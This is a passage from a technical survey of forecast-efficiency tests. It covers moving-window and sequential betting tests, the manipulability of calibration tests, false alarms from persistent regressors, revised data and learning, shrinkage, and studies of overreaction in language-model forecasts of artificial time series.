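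In *Forecast Rationality Tests in the Presence of Instabilities*, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2014) handle cancellation over time by running the regression in a moving window and taking the largest test statistic. Because the largest of many statistics is often high by chance, it has to pass a higher threshold. For a test of two coefficients with windows that each cover 40% of the record, the threshold is 10.9 instead of 6.0.

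In simulations of about 100 forecasts where the flaw reversed direction partway through, the standard efficiency test never detected one size of flaw, while the moving-window test detected it 64% of the time. When the flaw was constant, the standard test did better because it used all of the forecasts at once. In one case, it detected the flaw 80% of the time, compared with 66% for the moving-window test.

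Rossi and Sekhposyan found the same kind of cancellation in the Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts from 1968 to 2008, which were too low in the 1970s and too high in the 1980s and 1990s. The standard test over the whole period did not reject efficiency, but the moving-window test did.

### Checking as the outcomes arrive

A tester may prefer to check after each new outcome and stop once the evidence is strong enough. With ordinary tests, each check adds another chance of a false alarm. In simulations from Henzi and Ziegel's *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (2021), stopping this way raised the false-alarm rate of common tests from the intended 5% to as much as 15%.

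The proposed tests work like bets against the system. The tester starts with a capital of 1 and bets at the odds the system's forecasts imply. If the system gives every project a 0.5 chance of being late, the tester can bet using a probability of 0.6 for projects with a warning and 0.4 for the rest. After each outcome, the capital is multiplied by the probability the tester gave to what happened, divided by the probability the system gave to it. The multiplier is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 when the outcome the tester considered more likely occurs, and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 otherwise. If 0.5 were right for every project, the average multiplier would be 1, so the tester could not expect to gain.

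A result called Ville's inequality limits how often luck can make the tester rich. If the forecasts are correct,

P(capital ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

so at the 5% level the tester can reject efficiency whenever the capital reaches 20, no matter how often anyone checks.

If the warning matters as much as the tester believes, the logarithm of the capital grows by an average of 0.6 · ln 1.2 + 0.4 · ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020 per project. The capital takes about 150 projects on average to reach 20, and roughly 220 to have an 80% chance of having done so. A one-sided test with a sample size fixed in advance would need only about 150 for 80% power. Henzi and Ziegel describe this loss of power as a general consequence of being able to stop at any time, although Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) found the sequential tests in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* competitive with existing tests in simulations.

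A tester can also split the capital among bets on 20 signals. If only one bet succeeds, that bet has to multiply its stake by 400, which would take about 300 projects on average. *Martingale Tests for Model Misspecification in Bayesian Sequence Prediction* goes further and lets a neural network choose some of the bets used to monitor an algorithm that predicts sequences.

When forecast horizons overlap, the test again needs stronger evidence. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) describes a method that runs a separate betting account for each group of non-overlapping forecasts, averages the highest capital each account has reached, and applies a further penalty. For forecasts twelve months ahead, that average has to reach about 135 instead of 20. When Grob and colleagues monitored inflation forecasts from several statistical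 models, they found that calibration failed mainly in distinct episodes, such as the financial crisis in the United States and the rise in euro-area inflation after the pandemic. Tests on the full sample often missed these failures.

### Forecasts that influence outcomes

More data may not reveal an omission if people act on the forecasts. *A Note on the Rationality Test* (Ilek, 2016) shows that standard tests have low power when expectations strongly push the economy in the direction people expect. Badly formed expectations can then pass the tests, because acting on them partly brings about the expected outcome.

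Suppose a manager moves staff away from projects that the system expects to be late, which makes them later. Let m be the chance of lateness without this influence, and suppose that the actual chance is af + (1 − a)m, where a measures the forecast's influence. The average error is then

af + (1 − a)m − f = (1 − a)(m − f)

so the influence shrinks every predictable error by the same factor. With a = 0.8, a system that answers 0.5 for every project has a slope on the warning of 0.04 instead of 0.2, and a tester needs about 4,900 forecasts instead of 190. With a = 1, every forecast is correct on average, and no sample is large enough. The tester can solve the problem by keeping the forecasts from anyone who could act on them until the outcomes are known.

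### Passing a test without knowledge

A forecaster that knows nothing about the events can also pass some tests by exploiting how they work. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, give an example for a test that compares the average forecast with the frequency of the event. The forecaster first answers 0.5, then answers 1 whenever the event has happened more often than it forecast and 0 whenever it has happened less often. Its errors never add up to more than 0.5 in either direction, so after 100 forecasts its average forecast is within 0.005 of the event's frequency.

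The same trick defeats an efficiency regression on the supplier's warning. A forecaster can keep one total for projects with a warning and another for the rest, without knowing what a warning means. Both average errors approach zero, so c and δ do too. After the first project in each group, the rule simply forecasts that group's last outcome again. These forecasts are much worse than the honest forecaster's, with a Brier score of 0.48 compared with 0.24. A calibration test would expose them, since only about half of the projects given a 100% chance of being late would be late.

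But an uninformed forecaster can also pass calibration tests. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can become calibrated on any sequence of outcomes by choosing its forecasts partly at random (recounted in Pomatto 2021, *Testable forecasts*). Sandroni (2003, *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*) generalized this to any test that reliably passes a forecaster who reports the true probabilities.

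The proof treats testing as a game between the forecaster and an opponent who chooses the outcomes. If the forecaster knew the opponent's strategy, including any randomization, it could report the true probabilities and almost certainly pass. The minimax theorem of game theory implies that, under suitable conditions, the forecaster can do about as well without knowing the strategy. So a single randomized forecasting method almost certainly passes, whatever the sequence of outcomes.

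Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to tests that may run for an unlimited time. Their theorem has three main assumptions:

- The test rarely rejects correct forecasts, whatever process generates the outcomes.
- It uses only the outcomes and the forecasts actually made, and not what the forecaster would have said if events had gone differently.
- The forecaster knows the test, or at least the probabilities with which the tester will choose each test.

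The theorem covers tests that check calibration separately on many chosen sets of cases, so adding more of these checks does not solve the problem. Shmaya proved a similar result for practically any test based on forecasts and outcomes, even one that uses infinitely many forecasts and outcomes.

The forecaster in these results also sees each outcome before making its next forecast. An AI system cannot use the running-total strategy if it answers every question before any outcome is known, as the models did in Wang and colleagues' study.

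### Tests that are harder to game

One reply is to drop the first assumption and restrict the processes that could have generated the data. Pomatto shows why the restriction matters with a test that a forecaster passes by giving the observed sequence a higher probability than a fixed benchmark does. An uninformed forecaster can start from the benchmark, pick one possible sequence at random, set its probability to zero, and raise the probability of all the others. It fails only if the sequence it ruled out occurs. With ten yes-or-no outcomes there are 1,024 possible sequences, so its chance of failing is less than 0.1%.

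The trick works only if the tester allows such an artificial forecast. Pomatto proves that if the tester accepts only forecasts that fit a suitable theory of the data, the tester can reliably distinguish informed from uninformed forecasters by comparing their forecasts with those of an observer who begins with a spread of beliefs over all the processes the theory allows. This method works if and only if some such spread leads to predictions that differ enough from those of every allowed process.

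Some restrictions are insufficient. Olszewski and Sandroni show that their result still holds if all probabilities must lie within a known range, such as 0.2 to 0.8. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) shows that when the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their probability, a test that cannot be gamed exists if the data are unlimited, but not if they are finite.

Another way to detect omitted information is to compare forecasters. In *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, Feinberg and Stewart (2008) group cases by the combination of forecasts that two or more forecasters give. If one repeatedly says 40% when another says 30%, the frequency in those cases can't match both. They prove that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes, and that an uninformed one tested alongside it fails for all but a topologically small set of possible processes, which doesn't mean an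 improbable set. Two copies of an AI system that leave out the same warning would agree, so the comparison needs a forecaster that doesn't share the omission.

Two other approaches seem harder to put into practice. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) constructs a test for forecasters that state in advance what they would predict after every possible history. A tester could approximate this by giving copies of an AI system many invented histories. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) instead limits the forecaster's computing power. It describes a fast test that an uninformed forecaster can always pass only if it can solve computationally hard problems.

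A simpler approach is to measure accuracy as well as calibration. *Calibeating* (2022) recommends judging expertise by the Brier score, which is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. A forecaster can always make the calibration score small without expertise, but the refinement score shows how well the forecaster separates cases with different frequencies. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) likewise notes that calibration alone cannot distinguish expertise from an uninformative procedure. But a tester needs a better forecast for comparison to recognize a poor refinement score, as when a predictor reports correct averages based on only some of the available information.

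A pass is also more informative if the forecaster could not predict which signals the tester would check. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that for any forecasting strategy, there is a test in the class they study that the strategy will almost certainly fail on some sequence of outcomes. To use this result, a tester can choose the signals only after collecting the forecasts, as long as the choice doesn't depend on the errors.

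## When are errors predictable although nothing usable was left out?

A forecaster's errors can be predictable even if it used all the information it had. An average of several forecasts can have predictable errors even when the individual forecasts don't. Random variation in a model's answers can look like overreaction. A forecaster that loses more from errors in one direction has reason to err in the other. Other false alarms come from the data the tester uses, or from the tester's knowledge of how events turned out.

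### Slow-moving explanatory variables

Suppose an AI system forecasts inflation every month, and a tester regresses its errors on the latest interest rate available at each forecast date. Interest rates move slowly, and they tend to rise after inflation turns out higher than expected. Call the rate x and write

x_t = θx_{t−1} + η_t

The persistence θ is close to 1, and the surprise η_t has a correlation ρ with the forecast error e_t. If the forecasts are efficient, x_{t−1} doesn't help to predict e_t. But a regression with a constant compares each x_{t−1} with the average rate over the whole record, which includes later months. An inflation surprise that causes a positive error also raises the rates in those months. If η_t and e_t both have a variance of one, an error of +1 goes with an average that is higher by about ρ(1 + θ + θ² + …)/T in a record of T months. The rate before a positive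 error therefore tends to be low relative to the average, and the fitted slope tends to be negative even though the system left nothing out.

Mankiw and Shapiro (1985), in *Do We Reject Too Often?*, used simulations to show that this can strongly bias tests toward rejection in samples of the size economists usually have. The bias was worse when they removed a time trend from the data. Campbell and Dufour (1991), in *Over-rejections in rational expectations models*, simulated a version of the same model with 100 observations per sample. The forecasts were efficient, so a standard test at the 5% level should have rejected 5% of the time:

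| Correlation ρ | Persistence θ | Standard t-test | Sign test | Rank test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 5.2% | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 8.1% | 3.4% | 4.0% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 18.4% | 2.9% | 5.0% |

The rate of false rejections can be much higher. Stock and West's *Integrated regressors* cites a related study by Mankiw and Shapiro in which a test with a time trend rejected a true hypothesis 61% of the time. The variable was a random walk, which has no tendency to return to an average.

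Campbell and Dufour's sign test avoids the problem by comparing each x_{t−1} only with the average of the values up to that date. The tester counts how often the error is positive when x was above its running average or negative when x was below it. If every error is equally likely to be positive or negative whatever happened before, the count behaves like the number of heads in fair coin tosses. Because the count is a whole number, the test in the table has an actual false-alarm rate of 3.5%. The rank test also gives more weight to larger products of the error and the deviation. Campbell and Dufour proved in *Exact Nonparametric Orthogonality and Random Walk Tests* (1995) that tests of both types have the correct false-alarm rate in a wide class of models.

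These tests can also be more powerful than the t-test. With ρ = 0.9, θ = 0.99 and a true slope of 0.10, the rank test detected the pattern in 56% of samples, compared with 38% for the t-test after Campbell and Dufour adjusted its threshold to give the correct false-alarm rate. With ρ = 0, the t-test was better, at 53% compared with 35% for the rank test.

The sign test doesn't work for probability forecasts because it assumes that positive and negative errors are equally likely. An efficient forecast of 0.9 has an error of +0.1 nine times out of ten and −0.9 otherwise, so its errors average zero but most are positive. Henzi and Ziegel's betting tests are a better choice. They remain valid even if outcomes affect later values of x, as long as the tester chooses each bet using only past information.

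A simpler remedy is to add an earlier value of the same variable to the regression. Galbraith, Dolado and Banerjee (1987), in *Rejections of Orthogonality in Rational Expectations Models*, simulated regressions with two explanatory variables and 120 observations. When the errors were perfectly correlated with the surprises in a variable with a persistence of 0.999, the t-test on that variable rejected up to 42% of the time. Adding the variable's previous value lowered the worst rate to 7%. The reason is that

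δ₁x_{t−1} + δ₂x_{t−2} = δ₁(x_{t−1} − x_{t−2}) + (δ₁ + δ₂)x_{t−2}

so δ₁ now measures the effect of the latest change, which is not slow-moving. The level is still in the regression, and a joint test of the coefficients still rejected 26% of the time. Galbraith and colleagues argued that economists may have overstated the problem, because in some of their simulations a small influence of one variable on the other was enough to bring the rates back to about 5%.

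A sample of ordinary length can't distinguish a persistence of 1 from one slightly below it, so measuring the persistence first doesn't solve the problem. Cavanagh, Elliott and Stock (1995), in *Inference in Models with Nearly Integrated Regressors*, calculated the false-alarm rate when a tester first checks whether the variable is a random walk and then picks the threshold accordingly. With a correlation of 0.9, the rate could reach 33%, or 64% with a time trend in the regression. With a correlation of 0.3 and no trend, it was at most 7.5%. They recommend thresholds that allow for the worst case among the plausible values of persistence, and found that this often reduces the test's power only slightly.

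This false alarm is unlikely for the late projects. One project's outcome doesn't affect whether another gets a warning, so the errors don't feed back into the explanatory variable. The risk is greatest when an AI system forecasts a single series repeatedly and the explanatory variable is either slow-moving, such as an interest rate, or the forecast itself.

### Revised and mismeasured outcomes

Statistical agencies often revise their figures several times. Ziembińska (2021) points out in *Quality of Tests of Expectation Formation for Revised Data* that the result of a test can then depend on which release the tester treats as the outcome. Suppose an agency's first estimates of growth are on average 0.2 percentage points below its final ones. An efficient forecaster who predicts the final figure will have an average error of −0.2 percentage points against the first release. Revisions that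 nobody could have predicted only make the errors noisier.

Forecasters may also differ in which data release they are trying to predict. Ziembińska tested forecasts of the Polish economy and rejected efficiency for the European Commission, but not for Poland's central bank or the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Only the central bank appeared to be predicting the final figures. A tester can avoid this ambiguity by naming the release in the question, as Wang and colleagues did when they asked about the first estimate of UK growth.

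Explanatory variables need the same care. If the tester takes last quarter's unemployment rate from a current database, the figure may include revisions published after the forecast date. The tester needs the figure as the agency first published it.

For yes-or-no questions, even purely random mistakes in recording outcomes create predictable errors. If a share q of the outcomes is recorded the wrong way round, an event with probability m appears in the records with probability

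(1 − q)m + q(1 − m) = q + (1 − 2q)m

If a share q = 0.1 of outcomes is recorded wrongly, projects with a 0.6 chance of being late appear late 58% of the time, and those with a 0.4 chance appear late 42% of the time. Regressing an efficient forecaster's errors on the warning then gives a slope of −0.04, and its Mincer-Zarnowitz slope is 0.8, so it looks overconfident. The distortion is largest for confident forecasts. Even if just 2% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, events with a 99% chance appear to happen 97% of the time. A tester can estimate q by checking a random sample of the records by hand, and then compare the recorded frequencies with q + (1 − 2q)f instead of the forecast probability f.

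Recording mistakes that depend on the signal are harder to correct. For example, managers who receive a supplier's warning might negotiate a new deadline, so that the records show a late project as on time. If 60% of projects with a warning are late, but one in ten of those is recorded as on time, only 54% appear late. A correct forecast of 0.6 would then have an average error of −0.06, and a tester could wrongly conclude that the system gives the warnings too much weight.

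Ziembińska describes a test by Patton and Timmermann that can be run without the outcome. The standard version regresses the outcome on an early forecast and each later forecast revision, and all of these coefficients should equal one. The tester can replace the outcome with the forecaster's last forecast, which avoids having to choose a release of the outcome data. This works only if the last forecast is efficient. If an AI system ignores supplier warnings throughout, its last forecast omits them too, so the test can miss the omission.

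### Learning and hindsight

An efficient forecaster's errors average zero given its information. That average covers every way the world might work, weighted by the probability the forecaster assigns to each. A tester sees only the outcomes of the one world that exists, and may know much more about it by the time of the test.

Suppose an AI system learns the result of each project before it forecasts the next, but doesn't know at first how much a warning matters. It starts as if it had already seen ten projects with a warning, five of them late. After n more such projects, k of them late, it forecasts (5 + k)/(10 + n). If the true chance of lateness is 0.6, the average error is

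0.6 − (5 + 0.6n)/(10 + n) = 1/(10 + n)

The error is 0.1 for the first project, 0.05 after 10, and 0.01 after 90. Someone who knew the true rate could have predicted that the early forecasts would be too low, but the system could not. If the true rate had been 0.4, the same forecasts would have been too high by the same amount.

This system learns quickly because each project provides direct evidence about the rate. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *Learning About the Long Run*, studied a problem in which learning takes decades. They modelled the US three-month Treasury bill rate as the sum of two parts that nobody observes separately, one that changes permanently and one that fades. Their simulated forecasters start in 1951 with beliefs about how persistent each shock is, update these beliefs by Bayes' rule as the real data arrive, and report their best forecasts. They waste nothing,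 but their forecasts fail the standard tests in much the same way as those of the Survey of Professional Forecasters:

| Test | Professional forecasters | Simulated learners |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, four quarters ahead | −0.70 | −0.51 |
| Mincer-Zarnowitz slope, four quarters ahead | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Error-revision slope, three quarters ahead | 0.62 | 0.89 |

The match is close partly because Farmer and colleagues searched for the starting beliefs that best reproduced the professionals' errors. Under those beliefs, most movements in interest rates come from shocks that fade, with a half-life of about eight months. They consider this a reasonable view to have held in 1951, because yields on British government perpetual bonds had never exceeded 6% since 1727. After 1951, interest rates rose for three decades and then fell for nearly four.

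They also ran simulations in which they knew the truth. Each of the 500 samples had 275 quarters of data, and the forecasters used the correct type of model but had to learn its parameters. These are the average error-revision slopes:

| Starting beliefs | One quarter ahead | Two quarters | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred on the truth | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Too little persistence | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
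| Too much persistence | −0.52 | −0.55 | −0.53 |

The same learning rule can produce apparent underreaction or overreaction, depending on which way the starting beliefs were wrong. When the forecasters started out assuming too little persistence, they were still well short of the truth after almost 70 years. A permanent change and a slowly fading one look nearly the same from quarter to quarter, so forecasters learn little from each new figure about which occurred.

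In these simulations, the Mincer-Zarnowitz slope four quarters ahead averaged 0.83 even when starting beliefs were centred on the truth, slightly below the 0.86 for the real forecasts. The low slope probably comes from persistence rather than learning, because the explanatory variable in the regression is an interest rate forecast, which moves very slowly. A slope of 0.86 is therefore weak evidence against the professionals.

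The learning argument applies best to events that are rare or unfold over decades. Farmer and colleagues note that a forecaster soon learns patterns that repeat often, such as daily and yearly weather cycles. But a language model with fixed weights can't learn from outcomes after its training unless someone puts them in the prompt. If the world changes after its training cutoff, its forecasts may keep missing in the same direction for as long as people use it, even though nothing it had seen pointed to the change.

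### Checking forecasts in real time

A tester can reduce hindsight by requiring that the pattern would have been useful at the time. Eva and Winkler (2023) argue in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation* that rejecting rational expectations requires predicting errors that were not used to estimate the regression. Farmer (2023) describes the procedure in *Discussion of "A Comprehensive Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation"*. At each date, the tester runs the efficiency regression on past forecasts only, adds the predicted error to the new forecast, and later checks whether the corrected forecast was more accurate than the original.

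Many well-known patterns fail this check. Eva and Winkler found that the usual regressions often predict new errors poorly and could not have helped forecasters who had only the information available at the time. The average error in interest rate forecasts was an exception. Even that error may not show that forecasters left out usable information, since the simulated learners also forecast interest rates that were too high on average. When rates fall for decades, a correction based on past errors can keep working even though nobody had good reason to expect the fall to continue.

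A failed correction doesn't prove that the forecasts were efficient either, because the tester has to estimate the correction from limited data. Estimating two coefficients from n past forecasts adds about 2σ²/n to the squared error, where σ² is the variance of the unpredictable part of the outcome. For the late projects, σ² is 0.24, and a perfect correction for a dropped warning would reduce the squared error by 0.01. The tester therefore needs more than about 48 past projects before the estimated correction improves the forecasts on average. If the system gives the warning half its proper weight, the possible reduction is 0.0025 and the tester needs about 190 projects. If the system drops the warning in one file in ten, the tester needs about 4,800.

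Some real-time comparisons have found large avoidable errors. Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma (2022), in *Belief Distortions and Macroeconomic Fluctuations*, used machine learning to build a benchmark for survey forecasts of inflation and economic growth. They found that even professional forecasters relied too much on their own judgement and too little on public information. Farmer and colleagues report that the same work also found that adding past forecast revisions to a forecasting model made its new forecasts worse, even though these revisions predict errors in the standard tests. So the benchmark supports the claim that forecasters waste information, but it doesn't support every regression that seems to show this.

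In *The Prestakes of Stock Market Investing*, Bianchi, Lee and colleagues (2025) extended the method to investors, whose predictable mistakes they call "prestakes". According to a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, *Are There Predictable Errors in Investor Expectations?* (2026), they trained an algorithm on data from 1970 to 2005 and used it to make forecasts for 2005 to 2023. For each forecast, the algorithm could use only what investors could have known at the time, including 92 macroeconomic indicators, 147 financial variables and the text of about a million *Wall Street Journal* articles. It could depart from the survey forecast only if this had improved accuracy in a test period immediately beforehand.

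The algorithm was 63% more accurate than the median stock analyst at predicting corporate earnings growth. It was 26% to 35% more accurate than surveys of individual investors, finance chiefs and professional forecasters at predicting stock returns over one year. During the financial crisis, it used credit risk indicators, Treasury market data and surprises in Federal Reserve policy, all of which moved sharply before earnings fell. Survey respondents gave these signals little attention and showed little evidence of learning from past errors.

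This is stronger evidence of unused information than a regression over the whole period, because each forecast came before its outcome in the data. Some hindsight remains, because the researchers designed the algorithm after most of these events, and an analyst in 2005 might not have known that such a method would work. The advantage in predicting negative returns was most notable in only two episodes, 2008 and 2022. The benchmark also can't show why the analysts' published numbers were worse, since analysts may have reasons to publish optimistic forecasts.

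The two lines of research are compatible. The simulated learners studied by Farmer and colleagues were given only the interest rate itself, and their typical error was only about 3% smaller than the professionals', even though they also had slightly more recent data. A forecaster may use the history of one series about as well as anyone could and still neglect many others. To test an AI system in the same way, a tester can train a second model on questions resolved before each forecast date, give it the same files, and see whether it improves on the system's next forecasts.

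### Shrinkage

Frank, Gao and Yang (2023) argue in *Behavioral Machine Learning?* that good statistical practice can make forecasts fail the error-revision test. A forecaster has to estimate from limited data how strongly outcomes respond to a signal. Pulling the estimate toward zero makes it biased but less sensitive to chance variation in the sample, and this often makes forecasts more accurate overall. Many machine-learning methods use this technique, called shrinkage or regularization.

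In their model, a forecaster wants to predict a quantity whose true value has persistence θ and variance S. The forecaster sees a signal z, which is the true value plus noise with persistence φ and variance N. It forecasts the next value by multiplying the latest signal by

θS / (S + N + λ)

where λ is a penalty that controls the amount of shrinkage. (This assumes that outcomes move one for one with the true value.) The error-revision slope is then

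[(1 − θ²)λ − θ(θ − φ)N] / [(1 − θ²)S + (1 + θ² − 2θφ)N]

If persistence is 0.8, the noise has no persistence, and both variances equal 1, the denominator is 0.36 + 1.64 = 2. Without shrinkage, the numerator is −0.64 and the slope is −0.32. With a penalty of 0.5, the numerator rises to 0.18 − 0.64 = −0.46 and the slope is −0.23. So the forecasts fail the test even without shrinkage, and in this case shrinkage brings the slope closer to zero.

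The failure without shrinkage comes from the assumption that the forecaster uses only the latest signal. Because each signal is noisy, earlier ones also contain information about the current true value. The best forecast in this example, which a standard method called the Kalman filter gives, is

0.3z_t + 0.15z_{t−1} + 0.075z_{t−2} + …

with each weight half the one before. The forecaster in the model instead uses 0.4z_t and drops the rest. Its error has a covariance of 0.32 with the previous signal, which the forecaster had already used to make its previous forecast. The revision is 0.4(z_t − 0.8z_{t−1}), so the neglected signal enters it with a minus sign and makes the slope negative.

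The table compares the average squared error in predicting the next true value:

| Forecast | Error-revision slope | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| All signals, properly weighted | 0 | 0.60 |
| Latest signal, no shrinkage | −0.32 | 0.68 |
| Latest signal, penalty of 0.5 | −0.23 | 0.69 |
| Latest signal, penalty of 1.78 | 0 | 0.75 |

The slope of −0.32 therefore correctly shows that the forecaster left information unused. It would be a false alarm only if the forecaster no longer had the earlier signals, as when a language model starts each session with no memory of earlier ones. With a penalty of 1.78, the effects of the two flaws on the slope cancel, so the least accurate forecast passes the test.

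Shrinkage also makes every forecast in this example worse, because the model's forecaster already knows the persistence and the variances. When a forecaster has to estimate such things, shrinkage is a useful form of learning. The system that started as if it had seen ten projects was also shrinking, because after ten real projects it moved its forecast only halfway from 0.5 to the frequency it had observed. Someone who later learned the true rate could predict its errors, but the system couldn't. Frank and colleagues are right that sensible shrinkage can fail an efficiency test, but it fails because the test uses hindsight, and their formula doesn't isolate that effect.

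They also tested forecasts of company earnings from 1986 to 2019, with almost 100,000 observations for one-year forecasts and about 59,000 for two-year forecasts. They compared stock analysts with three machine-learning methods. Ridge regression is a linear regression with shrinkage, while gradient boosting and random forests combine many decision trees.

| Forecaster | One-year slope | One-year squared error | Two-year slope | Two-year squared error |
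|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 0.114 | 0.959 | −0.003 | 1.988 |
| Ridge regression | 0.006 | 0.918 | −0.606 | 4.011 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.058 | 0.901 | −0.233 | 2.088 |
| Random forest | 0.044 | 0.892 | −0.237 | 2.076 |

At one year, the machine-learning methods were more accurate than the analysts and came closer to passing the test. At two years, they were less accurate than the analysts and failed the test badly. Ridge regression had the most negative slope and about twice the analysts' squared error, so its failure seems to reflect a real weakness. When Frank and colleagues removed a set of financial ratios from the inputs, the ridge slope moved closer to zero, to −0.190.

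Their best evidence comes from varying the amount of shrinkage directly. For gradient boosting at one year, the slope fell from 0.675 with the strongest shrinkage to −0.040 with the weakest. The most accurate setting had a slope of 0.058, which was statistically significant but had very little effect. Revisions had a standard deviation of about 0.9, so the predictable part of the error had a variance of about 0.058² × 0.9² = 0.003, or 0.3% of the average squared error. With enough data, a tester can find a significant slope even in forecasts that nobody could improve much.

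The regressions may also have some of the bias that slow-moving variables cause. They compare each company's revisions with its average revision over the whole period, including revisions made after the error. Good news about earnings raises later forecasts, which raises this average and can push the slope down.

Frank and colleagues then looked for signs of shrinkage among the analysts themselves. They found the educational backgrounds of 858 analysts and classed 173 as technically trained. Free software made machine-learning methods much easier to use from about 2013, and Frank and colleagues expected the technical group to adopt them faster. The slope fell by 0.167 for technical analysts, from 0.020 before 2013 to −0.147 afterwards, and by 0.121 for the others, from 0.107 to −0.014. If the four estimates are independent, the standard error of the 0.046 difference between these declines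 is about 0.1, so the larger decline among technical analysts could easily be chance. In the model, more shrinkage raises the slope, so explaining a decline also requires an extra assumption. Frank and colleagues suggest that analysts had been shrinking their forecasts even more when they worked by hand, but they did not know which analysts used machine learning.

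## What have the tests found in language-model forecasters?

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, used artificial series to run the error-revision regression on Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025. With an artificial series, a tester knows the best possible forecast at every date, and the model cannot have learned the outcomes in training.

### Overreaction in artificial series

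Every series followed

x_t = ρx_{t−1} + ε_t

where ε_t is a random shock with a standard deviation of 20 and ρ is the persistence. If ρ is 0, past values carry no information about the next one, and the best forecast is always zero. If ρ is 1, the series is a random walk and the best forecast is the latest value. The model received the last 40 values as numbers and forecast the changes over the next one and two periods. It forecast again after each new value, so it made two forecasts of every value, one period apart. The revision is the difference between them.

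| Persistence ρ | Original model | With a warning about extrapolation | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.456 | −0.438 | −0.073 |
| 0.2 | −0.448 | −0.344 | −0.059 |
| 0.4 | −0.365 | −0.286 | −0.068 |
| 0.6 | −0.362 | −0.224 | −0.045 |
| 0.8 | −0.315 | −0.155 | −0.003 |
| 1.0 | −0.260 | −0.150 | −0.027 |

Each coefficient comes from 1,248 forecasts, and all six for the original model are significantly negative. Gao and colleagues interpret the negative coefficients as overreaction. In 2023, Afrouzi and colleagues found the same pattern among people doing a similar task, and the overreaction was strongest where persistence was lowest.

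Prompting helped only a little. Telling the model that it was a sophisticated rational investor left the coefficients almost unchanged, at −0.472 to −0.255. Describing extrapolation bias and telling the model to avoid it moved them closer to zero, mostly for the persistent series. Gao and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on about 30,000 examples from other series, using the conditional mean as the correct answer. On the original test series, none of the fine-tuned model's coefficients was significant even at the 10% level.

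### What noise alone would produce

Suppose instead that a forecaster knows the best forecast but adds independent noise with standard deviation s every time it answers. Its latest forecast of x_{t+1} is ρx_t + u_t, and its earlier one was ρ²x_{t−1} + u_{t−1}. The error is then ε_{t+1} − u_t and the revision is ρε_t + u_t − u_{t−1}. Only u_t appears in both, with opposite signs, so the error-revision slope is

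−s² / (400ρ² + 2s²)

If ρ is 0, the slope is −0.5 however small the noise is, so the slope of −0.456 can't distinguish overreaction from noise. It can't measure the size of an overreaction either. Successive values of the series are independent when ρ is 0, so a forecaster that wrongly predicted 1% of the latest value at both horizons would also have a slope of −0.5.

The decline across the rows of the table is no more decisive. As ρ rises, the revision contains more real news, so the same noise affects the slope less. With s set to 14.7, which I chose to match the last coefficient, the formula gives −0.50, −0.48, −0.44, −0.38, −0.31 and −0.26.

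These are close to the measured values, although the −0.365 measured at ρ = 0.4 is closer to zero than noise of this size would produce.

The spread of the forecasts is more informative. With ρ = 0, the best forecast is constant, but the model's one-period forecasts had a standard deviation of 18.9. Since past values can't predict the next shock, this variation added about 357 to an unavoidable mean squared error of 400. Always repeating the latest value would produce a standard deviation of 20, so overreaction is a plausible explanation, but noise could produce the same spread.

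Averaging repeated answers would help separate noise from overreaction. Gao and colleagues always took the model's most probable next token, so repeating a question would give nearly the same answer. A tester would have to reword the prompt or sample the model's words partly at random. Averaging n answers with independent noise divides the noise variance by n. With ρ = 1 and s = 14.7, averaging ten answers would move a slope caused by noise from −0.26 to −0.05, but a slope caused by overreaction would remain. With ρ = 0, the slope would stay at −0.5 whether noise or overreaction caused it, because averaging shrinks the noise in the error and in the revision together. In that case the tester should look at the spread, which would fall from 18.9 to about 6 if it were all noise.

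The spread is also a better measure of what fine-tuning achieved. With ρ = 0, the standard deviation of the one-period forecasts fell to 4.0, and the squared error they added fell from 357 to about 16. Little room for improvement remained, since a forecaster that estimated the mean and the persistence from 40 values by ordinary regression would have a standard deviation of about 4.5. The two-period forecasts remained poor. The right answer was always zero, but they averaged 6.0 with a standard deviation of 12.1. Their errors make the revisions larger, which pulls the slope towards zero. If the standard deviation of both forecasts had fallen to 4.0, the slope could still have been −0.5 despite the better forecasts.

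### Forecasts and the latest value

A regression of the forecasts on the latest value avoids this problem, because independent noise in the forecasts ends up in the residual. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, used this method on the same kind of series. They showed models a chart of past values, asked for forecasts s periods ahead, and estimated

forecast of x_{t+s} = c + ρ̂^s · x_t + u

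where ρ̂ is the persistence that the forecasts imply. For an efficient forecaster that knows the process, ρ̂ equals ρ.

In forecasts one period ahead, the implied persistence was close to the true value for three large models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It was too high for GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Bini and colleagues class as smaller models, especially when the true persistence was low. In forecasts five periods ahead, it was also too high for the large models. Part of that five-period error may come from the measure, because it takes the fifth root of the weight on the latest value. If the true persistence is zero, a weight of 0.01 implies a persistence of 0.40.

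Telling the large models what kind of equation generated the data made their one-period forecasts worse. They used the extra information badly, so adding a relevant fact to a prompt does not guarantee a more efficient forecast.

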